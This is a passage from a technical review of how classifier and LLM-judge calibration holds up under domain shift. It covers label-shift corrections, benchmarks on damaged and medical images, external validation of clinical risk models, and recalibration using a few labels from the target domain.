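Large weights are a problem even when they are correct, because a few cases then dominate the average. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this problem. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, 1,000 labelled cases have an effective sample size of about 735. If only 1% of the source questions were about arithmetic, each arithmetic question would need a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would fall to about 16.

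Dong and colleagues avoid weights for this reason. They train the classifier so that source and target inputs with the same score have the same average chance of each outcome, which is their condition for a stable curve. They estimate these unknown chances with an extra part of the network, trained on source labels. In a difficult shift from other digit images to photographs of house numbers, a small network had an ECE of 61.9% without calibration, 63.7% with an importance-weighting method (TransCal) and 21.5% with their method. An ECE of 21.5% is still poor, perhaps because the estimated chances also have to carry over to the new images.

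### Adjusting for label shift

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π_P and π_Q be the shares of positives in the source and the target. For a given input, the odds of a positive outcome are P(x | Y=1)/P(x | Y=0) times the overall odds of a positive. The first factor stays the same, so a calibrated source score s becomes

$$s'=\frac{\frac{\pi_Q}{\pi_P}\,s}{\frac{\pi_Q}{\pi_P}\,s+\frac{1-\pi_Q}{1-\pi_P}(1-s)}$$

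If the share of flu patients rises from 5% to 20%, the correction raises a score of 0.5 to 0.83. It adds the same amount to the logit of every score, here log 4.75 ≈ 1.56, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1.

This correction requires that the distribution of inputs within each class stay the same, that the source scores already be calibrated, and that the value for π_Q be good. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible source classifier needs the correction in the target domain. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident, so one needs to recalibrate their scores before applying the ratio.

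π_Q may come from an outside source, such as public flu statistics. Otherwise, one has to estimate it from unlabelled target data with the Rogan–Gladen formula, by matching the score distributions, or with an iterative method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. Their method starts with the source's share of positives, adjusts the scores with the score-adjustment formula above, takes the average adjusted score as the new share, and repeats.

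The judge example shows how this connects the two assumptions. The source curve gives 0.75 for passed answers and 0.125 for failed ones. Averaging these over the target gives 62.5%, the stable-curve estimate. Adjusting the two values for that new share and averaging again gives 70.5%. Another round gives 75.3%, and further rounds settle at 83.3%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Someone who assumes a stable curve should therefore stop after the first average, while someone who assumes label shift should continue until the estimate settles.

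Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, compared corrections for both kinds of shift. For covariate shift, he moved sentiment classifiers between reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, gradually increasing the share of test reviews from the new site. None of the specialized calibration methods beat Platt scaling on average, though some did better when the source was Yelp, whose reviews of businesses differ most from film reviews. Mixing real datasets doesn't guarantee pure covariate shift, and the test sets were small. With 250 reviews and 15 bins, even calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an average error of about 1.0 on Moreo's scale (100 times squared ECE), and many of his results were between 0.5 and 3.

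The label-shift corrections did much better. Moreo created the shift himself by varying the share of positives in ten tabular datasets, so the label-shift assumption held by design. LasCal, a form of temperature scaling built for label shift, clearly beat Platt scaling overall. The iterative method from 2002 had lower error than LasCal on nine of the ten datasets when the classifier was logistic regression, whose scores are usually fairly well calibrated. With naive Bayes, which is known for poor calibration, LasCal had lower error on nine of the ten. This supports the advice to calibrate on the source first.

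### Arguing for one assumption over another

The best argument for what stays the same comes from knowing how the target cases were selected. If selection depends only on the score, as when a company sends answers scoring below 0.5 to a separate queue, the calibration curve stays the same. If selection depends only on the outcome, as in a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the class-conditional densities stay the same.

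When researchers don't know what stays the same between domains, many argue from cause and effect. A disease causes its symptoms, so when it becomes more common, symptoms should stay much the same among people who have it and among people who don't, which suggests label shift. With toxic comments, the words cause readers to take offence, which suggests covariate shift. Wu and Resnick show with product reviews that the same text can fit either pattern. The reviewer's opinion on whether to recommend the product comes before the text, but whether other readers find the review helpful depends on the text.

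The causal argument for covariate shift is incomplete, because a stable curve also requires that the mix of inputs at each score doesn't change in a way that alters how often the outcome occurs at that score. For language-model judges, for example, Lee and colleagues treat the correct label as a fixed function of the question and the response. Tasche points out that if the input determines the outcome, any two domains satisfy the definition of covariate shift. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge's curve, sensitivity or specificity will stay the same. That depends on whether the right and wrong answers in the new data are similar to the old ones.

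Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target's score distribution must be a mixture of the two class-conditional densities, so the assumption is wrong if no mixture fits well, though a good fit doesn't prove it right. Unlabelled data can't test the assumption of a stable curve, because any distribution of scores is compatible with it.

Wu and Resnick also suggest applying both assumptions to two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the classifiers give similar estimates. This would have worked in their simulations with stable densities. Assuming stable densities gave 60.2% for the strong classifier and 60.5% for the weak one, while assuming a stable curve gave 52.6% and 23.9%. The check is less informative when both classifiers are weak, because estimates that assume a stable curve then stay close to the source average and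 agree whether or not they are right.

If no argument for either assumption is convincing, one can report the estimates under both, but the true accuracy may lie outside their range. Suppose the system that makes only subtle errors gets just 30% of its answers right. The judge then passes 65.5% of all its answers. The estimated accuracy is 53% if the curve is stable and 59% if sensitivity and specificity are stable, both too high.

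## How well calibration has carried over in practice

Researchers have tested whether calibration holds in a new domain by collecting labels from that domain for photographs, medical scans, patients and language-model judges. Calibration error usually grew, though by very different amounts, and in a few cases it hardly changed.

### Damaged and redrawn images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on clean images, then tested them on images damaged in 16 ways, such as by blur, each at five strengths. They also tested networks that predict ad clicks on increasingly corrupted data. One version of each network used temperature scaling fitted on clean data. Another was an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

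The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

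A temperature fitted on clean images cut the median ECE on corrupted images by 61% for CIFAR-10 and 29% for ImageNet. This benefit shrank as the corruption grew more severe, because a single temperature corrects a fixed amount of overconfidence, while heavier corruption lowers accuracy further. Temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse on the ad data.

Ensembles stayed better calibrated on damaged images. A likely reason is that networks that make similar predictions on a clean image often make different ones on a damaged image, so their average becomes less confident. The ensemble's extra size doesn't seem to explain the result, since Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy damage. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

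This is covariate shift because the damage changes the image but not its label. The training data contained no damaged images, so reweighting the clean ones could not have produced the right curve.

Dong and colleagues tested more drastic domain shifts in 2026. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An appendix table appears to show ECE rising from 1.5% to 16.2% on digits, from 3.8% to 22.3% on PACS and from 1.5% to 55.8% on ImageNet-Sketch.

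Those "before" figures are doubtful. All three, including their standard deviations, match the paper's results elsewhere for a model calibrated with target labels. The "after" figures for PACS and ImageNet-Sketch match those of the uncalibrated model, although the appendix describes models calibrated on the source. The table may therefore compare two models on the same target instead of one model before and after a move.

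The paper's main results are safer evidence. They give the ECE on the target (in %) for several versions of each network:

| Target | Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature from source | Calibrated with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned digits (USPS) | ResNet-20 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| PACS photographs | ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
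| PACS photographs | DenseNet-121 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 1.5 |

Temperature scaling on source data barely improved calibration here. Calibrating with target labels removed almost all of the miscalibration, so these networks could be well calibrated on the new images.

Accuracy explains much of the difference from the damaged images. If a classifier is overconfident at every level, its top-label ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. An ECE of 80.8% then means accuracy was at most about 19%, when guessing among ten digits gives about 10%. The network misclassified most of the house numbers but was still highly confident, and no temperature chosen on images it classified well would have corrected this overconfidence.

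### Medical images

A vision-language model learns to match images with text, so it can classify a scan by comparing it with short descriptions of each diagnosis. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tuned eight such models on a few labelled images per category and tested them on other collections of the same image type. The tuning images came from Messidor for retinal photographs, RSNA18 for chest X-rays and PanNuke for tissue samples.

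They tested whether the calibration method with the lowest ECE on a hospital's development data would also be among the best elsewhere. They ranked seven methods (counting no calibration as one) on the source data and again on each target, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation over 30 comparisons was −0.06. Seventeen were negative and 13 were positive, none of them significantly.

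The lack of significant results means little on its own, because seven methods form only 21 pairs, and at least 18 of them must keep their order for a two-sided test to be significant at the 5% level. The average is more informative. If the rankings were unrelated, its standard error would be about 0.06 for 30 independent comparisons, or about 0.09 after allowing for their reliance on only 12 source rankings. A strong positive relationship is therefore unlikely.

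But some of the rankings were probably close to arbitrary even on familiar data, where two of the methods had average ECEs of 4.44% and 4.45% with one model. Across random seeds, ECE had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 2.49 points, depending on the model. Messidor contains only 1,200 images, and even a perfectly calibrated model tested on all of them could have an ECE of up to about 5% from noise with the 20 bins used here. When Sharifdeen and colleagues switched to bins with equal numbers of cases, several of the retinal rankings carried over. The benchmark is good evidence against choosing a method based on a small difference in binned ECE, but weaker evidence that a large advantage would disappear.

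ECE rose in all 12 combinations of model and image type when no calibration method was used. The increases ranged from about 1 point (BioMedCLIP on X-rays, 7.8% to 9.0%) to 29 points (a CLIP model on retinas, 4.4% to 33.7%). The before and after figures are not directly comparable, because each "before" figure averages models tuned separately on every collection, including those later used as targets. The paper also reports the CLIP model's ECE on Messidor alone, 5.3%, so its large increase is not an artifact of the averaging. The model's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 32.9%.

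The most useful results are for a single tuning method, HiCroPL, because the paper lists its source and targets separately:

| Tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor | Messidor | 66.2% | 4.7% |
| Messidor | Messidor-2 | 49.4% | 3.3% |
| Messidor | EyePACS | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Messidor | APTOS | 48.4% | 24.0% |
| RSNA18 | RSNA18 | 40.4% | 3.3% |
| RSNA18 | COVIDX | 62.1% | 3.5% |

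Accuracy was almost the same on Messidor-2 and APTOS, yet calibration survived on one and collapsed on the other. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was at least 61.5% on Messidor and at most 52.7% on Messidor-2. It must have dropped by at least 8.8 points, which kept it in line with the lower accuracy. On APTOS it did not drop nearly enough, assuming the model was overconfident there. (The transfer experiments left out one of Messidor's disease grades, so the first row may describe a slightly different model.)

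A low ECE on new data can also be partly luck. One method in the benchmark, applied to another CLIP model, had an ECE of 28.3% on familiar retinal images and 14.5% on new ones, while accuracy fell from 72.1% to 29.0%. The simplest explanation is that average confidence stayed near 44%, which was far below accuracy on the familiar images and somewhat above it on the new ones. The same familiar-data figures also appear for a second model, possibly because of a copying error, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

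These cases are hard to classify as one kind of shift because the collections differ in equipment, patients and disease frequency, as Sharifdeen and colleagues point out. If doctors also graded the images by different standards, that would add conditional shift.

### Clinical risk models

Medicine has a longer tradition of such checks, called *external validation*, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from another hospital, country or period. They rarely report ECE and instead use two other numbers, which *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains.

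*Calibration-in-the-large* compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. It is the signed mean gap under another name, but clinical papers usually give it on the log-odds scale. As *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* sets out, one fits the intercept α in

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1)=\alpha+\text{logit}(s)$$

where the logit is again the logarithm of the odds. Zero is ideal, and a negative α means that the predicted risks are too high. The *calibration slope* is β in

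$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1)=\alpha'+\beta\,\text{logit}(s)$$

and its ideal value is 1. This is the same formula as Platt scaling. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With α′ = 0 and a slope of 0.63, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have the event 80% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have it 20% of the time.

Neither number can replace the calibration curve. A model that overestimates every patient's odds by a factor of two predicts a 33% risk for a patient whose true risk is 20%, yet its calibration slope is exactly 1. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, found that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

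Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Other researchers then tested the model on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predictions were too high and too extreme. The standard error of the intercept is about 0.03 with so many patients, so chance can't explain the overestimation.

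The direction of the error is surprising, because under pure label shift a model from a place with less disease should underestimate risk in a place with more. The change from 31% to 44% would give an intercept of about +0.56, but the actual intercept means that predicted odds were 2.8 times too high. If all the patients had had the same risk, the model would have put it at 69% instead of 44%. So the Innsbruck patients' inputs must have resembled those of much sicker patients. That could happen if doctors there recorded symptoms differently, or if the model lacked a predictor that differed between the centres. Either would be conditional shift with respect to the model's inputs.

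The cause of the slope is harder to identify. A model that has fitted the noise in its development data makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients, even those from the same hospital. A development sample of 5,677 makes such overfitting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A second example compares two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, validated on the same 2 million people in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, so judging them on ranking alone would have slightly favoured the worse-calibrated model. At a treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham 206. QRISK2 was built from British general practice records and the Framingham equations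 from a study begun in 1948 in a Massachusetts town, so the validation population was much closer to the one used to build QRISK2.

Calibration can worsen over time as well as across locations. Over about ten years, European fertility clinics began to transfer fewer embryos per treatment and got better at freezing the rest. Van Calster and colleagues note that such changes can undermine a model that predicts the chance of a live birth, because couples with identical records have different chances in different years. They also cite a 2017 study by Sharon Davis and others of calibration drift in models of acute kidney injury. This kind of drift is gradual, whereas the 2022 update to Perspective API changed the scores of online comments overnight.

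Small validation samples can make calibration seem to have carried over when it has not. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* used the same statistical methods in four fields to forecast whether a repeated experiment would again reach statistical significance. The calibration slopes were well below 1 in psychology and the social sciences but close to 1 in economics and philosophy. However, every field except psychology had so few studies that the confidence intervals were very wide, so the results in economics and philosophy are compatible with both perfect and fairly poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a calibration curve.

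### Language models on new questions

When a language model learns to express confidence on one set of questions, that confidence may not mean the same thing on another set. For example, the confidence that Yax and colleagues trained tracked accuracy only on questions close to the training questions, and tracked consistency on the rest. A recalibration map fitted to such scores could fail whenever the mix of subjects changed.

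The calibration of stated confidence also varies widely between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error was 0.086 on ConfidenceBench but 0.51 on Humanity's Last Exam. The second figure is a root-mean-square error, and the two tests used differently worded prompts, but these differences are unlikely to explain a sixfold increase. A more likely cause is the exam's filter, which kept questions that earlier models got wrong. This filter creates a covariate shift by strongly selecting for questions on which models are confidently wrong.

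Calibration can also change when the questions stay the same but the model changes. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked ECE during the training of two image classifiers and the fine-tuning of Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions. In all three, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. In one of the image classifiers, a ResNet-50, images with uncertain predictions early in training ended up with almost as much confidence as the easy ones.

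A recalibration map goes out of date if the system is trained further after the map is fitted. This is not one of the three kinds of shift, since the inputs and outcomes stay the same, but the system's scores change and the map was fitted to the old ones. After the kind of training that Xie and colleagues studied, a temperature fitted at the early stage would be too low.

### A judge in retail and telecom

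*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares human ratings of customer-service voice agents with those of two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It uses 120 conversations with retail customers and 122 with telecom customers, and compares the ratings on ten measures, including turn efficiency, user experience and two aspects of safety.

In retail, the correlation between the human and judge averages across the ten measures was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In telecom, it was 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.59 for GPT-5. Singh and colleagues conclude that a straight-line correction for each measure is reasonable in retail but may not be enough in telecom.

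The retail figures overstate how well the judges agree with humans. Nine of the ten measures lie between 0 and 1, but the tenth counts the turns an agent needs to recover from a speech-recognition error, and it averages about 2 in retail. One distant point can dominate a correlation among ten. Without that measure, the published averages give correlations of 0.70 and 0.76 in retail and 0.43 and 0.44 in telecom, so retail is still ahead, but by a much smaller margin. A correlation across measures also can't show that conversations with a higher judge score on one measure get a higher human score on it, which a correction requires.

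The averages do allow a rough test of whether a correction would carry over. Suppose someone divides the human average by GPT-4.1's average for each measure in retail, then multiplies the judge's telecom average by that ratio:

| Measure | Judge, telecom | After retail correction | Humans, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
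| Critical field accuracy | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Confirmation precision | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Safety recall | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The correction works very well for user experience, where the judge is too generous by about the same factor in both industries. It barely changes the size of the error for turn efficiency, moves the score in the wrong direction for confirmation precision, and is far too small for safety recall.

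Singh and colleagues offer an explanation for the safety scores. When a telecom customer has a locked SIM card, the agent should hand the customer over to a person. The judges sometimes credited this and sometimes treated it as an unfinished task. This looks like covariate shift, because such cases are more common in telecom than in retail and the judge's score doesn't distinguish a proper handover from a failure.

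The human ratings are an unreliable reference for some of the measures. In one telecom configuration, the three raters' average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0. One rater's retail averages are identical in all three configurations of the agent, so they give no information about how ratings vary between configurations. But all three raters scored telecom safety far higher than either judge did, so that gap doesn't depend on the choice of rater.

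### What the cases have in common

The cases use different measures, so the table is best read across each row. For the judge, the error is the absolute difference between the corrected average and the human average, which is zero in retail by construction.

| Case | Measure | Before | After | Probable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with source temperature, mild to heavy damage | ECE (lower and upper quartile) | 0.02 | 0.18 | Covariate, to unseen kinds of input |
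| HiCroPL, Messidor to Messidor-2 | ECE, 20 bins | 0.05 | 0.03 | Mixed |
| HiCroPL, Messidor to APTOS | ECE, 20 bins | 0.05 | 0.24 | Mixed |
| HiCroPL, RSNA18 to COVIDX | ECE, 20 bins | 0.03 | 0.04 | Mixed |
| Coronary disease, 18 centres to Innsbruck | Calibration slope | Near 1 if not overfitted | 0.63 | Conditional |
| GPT-4.1 judge, user experience, retail to telecom | Error of average | 0 | 0.02 | Little effect |
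| GPT-4.1 judge, safety recall, retail to telecom | Error of average | 0 | 0.63 | Covariate, more handovers |

Large calibration errors usually came with a large loss of accuracy. In the 12 uncalibrated settings of *MVC-Bench*, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the increase in ECE is about 0.7, or 0.5 without the two X-ray settings. But the loss of accuracy doesn't fully explain the calibration error, as Messidor-2 shows. A model stays calibrated in a harder domain if its scores fall along with its accuracy. Ensembles seem to help because they make this more likely.

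Similarity between source and target probably helps too. QRISK2 was evaluated in the country where it was developed, and Messidor-2 is an extension of Messidor. But these are only a handful of cases, and similarities are easy to find once one knows that calibration held. The X-ray collections had no such obvious connection, and ECE barely changed between them even though accuracy differed by 22 points.

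Averaging these results would not give a reliable estimate of the typical increase in calibration error. ImageNet-Sketch and similar benchmarks use deliberately large shifts, and a company that applies a calibration curve fitted in March to data from June will usually face a smaller one. Clinical validations are closer to ordinary use, but researchers may be more inclined to write up a model that failed.

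Binned ECE also distorts the size of the change in calibration error. Noise inflates it most when the true error is small, as it usually is before a model is moved to a new setting. An increase from 0.05 to 0.24 on a small test set may therefore understate how much calibration worsened. For the same reason, a drop from 0.05 to 0.03 is not evidence that calibration improved, and with about a thousand test images, calibration could have become modestly worse.

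## Using a few labels from the new domain to check or repair the curve

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled cases alone, however many labels it has from the old one. In the paper's example, every case in the new domain looks the same to a system and gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the cases are positive. The unlabelled data are identical in both situations, so a method without labels from the new domain has to give the same probability in both. If it gives 0.25, it is exactly right in one and off by 0.5 in the other. The safest choice, 0.5, is off by 0.25 in both.

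A few labels are enough to tell the two situations apart. Choosing between them by the majority of eleven randomly sampled labels is correct about 97% of the time.

Labels would also have helped with the earlier example of a judge that passed 80% of the answers in a new domain. The share of right answers was 62.5% if the calibration curve had stayed the same, and 83.3% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had. Suppose there are 10,000 answers and people label 100 of them, drawn at random:

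| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Judge failed | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The share of right answers is 65%, give or take 9 points. That rules out 83.3% and is compatible with 62.5%.

### What label-free methods assume instead

Methods that use no target labels need an assumption that rules out one of the two situations. Importance weighting, for example, assumes that the chance of each outcome given the full input is the same in the target as in the source.

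Kong and colleagues assume that a second, weaker model is calibrated in the new domain. In their example, the weaker model always forecasts a 50% chance that an investment will double, while the stronger model forecasts 10% and 70% equally often. Their method raises the stronger model's forecasts to 20% and 80%, the smallest change that brings their average to 50%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 if investments double half the time, but raises it by 0.01 if they double only 40% of the time.

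The method also can't help unless the two models' predictions conflict. If the stronger model predicted 30% and 70%, its average would already be 50%, and the method wouldn't change those predictions even if both groups doubled half the time. Kong and colleagues note that a small labelled set can provide evidence about whether the reference model is the better calibrated of the two. Someone with such a set could also use it directly on the stronger model.

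### An audit of 1,176 transfers

A common shortcut is to compare a system's accuracy in the old and new domains and treat a small difference as a sign that the old recalibration map still works. Afrin and Shihab tested this shortcut on 13 language-model judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then scored the model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. The test covered eight domains, including maths problems, general knowledge, summaries and code, with 40 items each.

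Each transfer used a map fitted for one judge on 24 items from one domain and tested on 24 items from another. There were 448 transfers with eight small open-weight judges, 224 with four somewhat larger ones, and 56 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the first 448 with answers from a different model brought the total to 1,176.

The accuracy gap does say something about calibration. ECE is never smaller than the signed mean gap, so for a map whose scores are right on average in the source,

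$$ECE_{\text{target}}\ \ge\ |\text{change in accuracy}|-|\text{change in average score}|$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while the average recalibrated score falls only from 0.80 to 0.70, the ECE on the new domain is at least 0.20.

However, a small gap does not guarantee a small ECE. Suppose half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and the scores are calibrated in the source. In one target, the scores remain calibrated. In another, the relationship is reversed, so answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in the source and both targets, so the gap is zero in all three, but ECE is 0 in the first target and 0.5 in the second.

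In the audit, the accuracy gap correlated at only 0.25 with the change in Brier score from source-fitted Platt scaling (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from the other model, the correlation was 0.09. For both sets of answers, the raw scores' Brier score on 16 labelled target items predicted the error after recalibration more reliably. Measuring the gap requires target labels anyway, so it makes more sense to use them to check the scores directly.

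### Sixteen labels and one parameter

These results are from the first 448 transfers. "Made worse" means the map gave a higher Brier score on the target than the raw scores did.

| Map | Labels used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, source | 24 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, source | 24 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, seven other domains | 168 | −0.163 | 17% |
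| Platt scaling, target | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, target | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize the contrast between 34% for Platt scaling fitted on source labels and 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels. These results differ in both the map and where the labels come from, and the choice of map seems to matter more. Switching from Platt to temperature scaling on source labels cuts the figure from 34% to 13%. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling includes a shift that matches the average score to the source's accuracy, which is a handicap when the target's accuracy is different. In a fifth of the source fits, Platt scaling's slope also fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same score.

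The raw scores were also so bad that almost any softening would have helped. Their average Brier score was 0.414. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 yields a Brier score of 0.25 without using any labels, and temperature scaling on target labels barely improved on that, at 0.243.

The stronger judges provide better evidence that target labels help. For the four somewhat larger open-weight judges, Platt scaling fitted on source labels made 55% of transfers worse and raised the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.181. For Sonnet 4.5, source-fitted scaling raised the average score from 0.232 to 0.284, while target-fitted scaling lowered it to 0.180 without making any transfer worse. However, target-fitted scaling doesn't depend on the source, so Sonnet's 56 transfers provide only eight separate tests of it.

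Importance weighting made no difference because the source and target questions had so little in common that the weights were nearly equal. A correction for label shift made 49% of transfers worse.

### A failure certificate that rarely fires

Afrin and Shihab also turned the bound into a *failure certificate*, which rejects a map only if labelled samples from both domains show, with 95% confidence, that the target ECE is above a chosen tolerance. They tested it with a tolerance of 0.10 on simulated populations built from the real records. Its lower bounds were always valid, but it rejected only 13% of the maps that were over the tolerance when it had 1,024 labels from each domain, and none when it had 256 or fewer.

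This is mostly due to the certificate's design. It allows separately for sampling error in each average it uses, and with 1,024 labels those allowances add up to 0.33, so the measured bound must exceed 0.43 before the certificate rejects a map. A simpler test averages the score minus the outcome over the target labels alone. With 1,024 labels, its margin of error is about 0.03 if the Brier score is at most 0.25. Both tests miss errors that cancel, so neither can be used to approve a map.

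### Better scores, worse decisions

Recalibrating scores can worsen decisions that use a fixed cut-off. In their audit, Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to every answer not accepted. The average penalty was 0.507 with raw scores. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven domains raised it to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the cut-off and reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%.

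The size of this increase is doubtful. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense if accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 1. But then, even if every accepted answer were wrong, the loss after recalibration would be only 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685. Either the calculation used a loss greater than 1 for wrong answers, which would make 0.5 the wrong cut-off, or one of the figures is wrong. It's still good advice to test a recalibrated score on the decision it will be used for.

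The audit has other limits, most of which Afrin and Shihab acknowledge. With 24 test items, the result of any single transfer is very noisy, and the 448 transfers come from only 64 combinations of judge and target. The answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of current systems. None of the labels came from people, and most of the labels for summaries came from a small language model because word overlap with the reference was inconclusive. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact numbers, since temperature scaling on target labels came first or tied for first in all ten random splits of the items.

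### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a routine check for people who use one judge to compare several systems:

1. Collect trusted labels for some of one system's answers, and fit a curve from judge score to trusted label. The curve can also take account of the answer's length, since judges often favour long answers.
2. Have each new system answer the prompts, run the judge on its answers, and map the scores through the curve.
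3. For each new system, collect trusted labels for a random 50 to 200 answers. Subtract the mapped score from each label and average the results. This is the *mean residual*.
4. If the mean residual is compatible with zero, use the curve for that system. If not, refit the curve with the system's own labels, or refuse to report an absolute score for it.

The mean residual is the expected deviation with its sign reversed. It also equals the error in the system's estimated average, because E[Y] − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)] for any curve f.

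In the example with 100 labels, the old curve gives 0.75 to passed answers and 0.125 to failed ones. The mapped average is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61, and the human average is 0.65. The mean residual is therefore +0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.12. The curve passes the test, but it could still be underrating the system by up to about 12 points. A passed test therefore means little without the interval, which is often wide at the sample sizes that Landesberg and Narayan suggest.

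They tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the curve on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then applied it to the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system told to give poor, confusing answers. The first three passed. The curve overrated the unhelpful system by an average of 31 points on a scale of 100 (a mean residual of −0.31). Every system received the same prompts, so only the answers differed.

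Landesberg and Narayan say that the curve still ranked this system last. Their explanation gives its corrected score as 0.48, against about 0.75 for the others. If that were right, its uncorrected score would have been 0.79 and it would have ranked first. 0.48 is more likely the uncorrected score, with a corrected score of about 0.17, because the method ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average and four of the ten pairs include this system.

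The trusted labels came from GPT-5, and the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model from the same company. The experiment therefore shows that a few labels can align a cheap model with an expensive one. People may disagree with both models, and a test against GPT-5 can't detect a bias that the two share. A system built to be bad is also easy to detect. A subtler case came from a test on code, where GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs and unit tests showed whether they were correct. The mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), so the judge scored its own programs too high on average.

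The curve improved the estimated averages much more than the ranking. With answer length taken into account, the typical error fell from 0.083 to 0.026, while the share of pairs ranked correctly rose only from 90.9% to 94.4%. The 95% intervals built from raw judge scores never contained the true value, while those that allowed for uncertainty in the curve did about 95% of the time.

A mean residual of zero doesn't imply an ECE of zero. In the reversed target from the audit, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the mean residual is zero while ECE is 0.5. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter check that computes the mean residual in each of ten score groups. With 100 labels, each group gets ten, which is enough to detect a reversal but little else.

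### Correcting only the average

Estimating a system's average quality doesn't require a correct curve. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two families of correction. One models the judge's error rates, as the Rogan–Gladen formula does. The other, which includes prediction-powered inference, treats the judge's verdict as a rough stand-in for the human label and uses a few human labels to remove the verdict's average bias. Prediction-powered inference was unreliable in the earlier example because the labels came from the source domain. When the labels are drawn at random from the target domain, it needs no assumption about what stayed the same between the domains.

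Let n be the number of labelled cases and N the number of cases with a judge score. The estimate is

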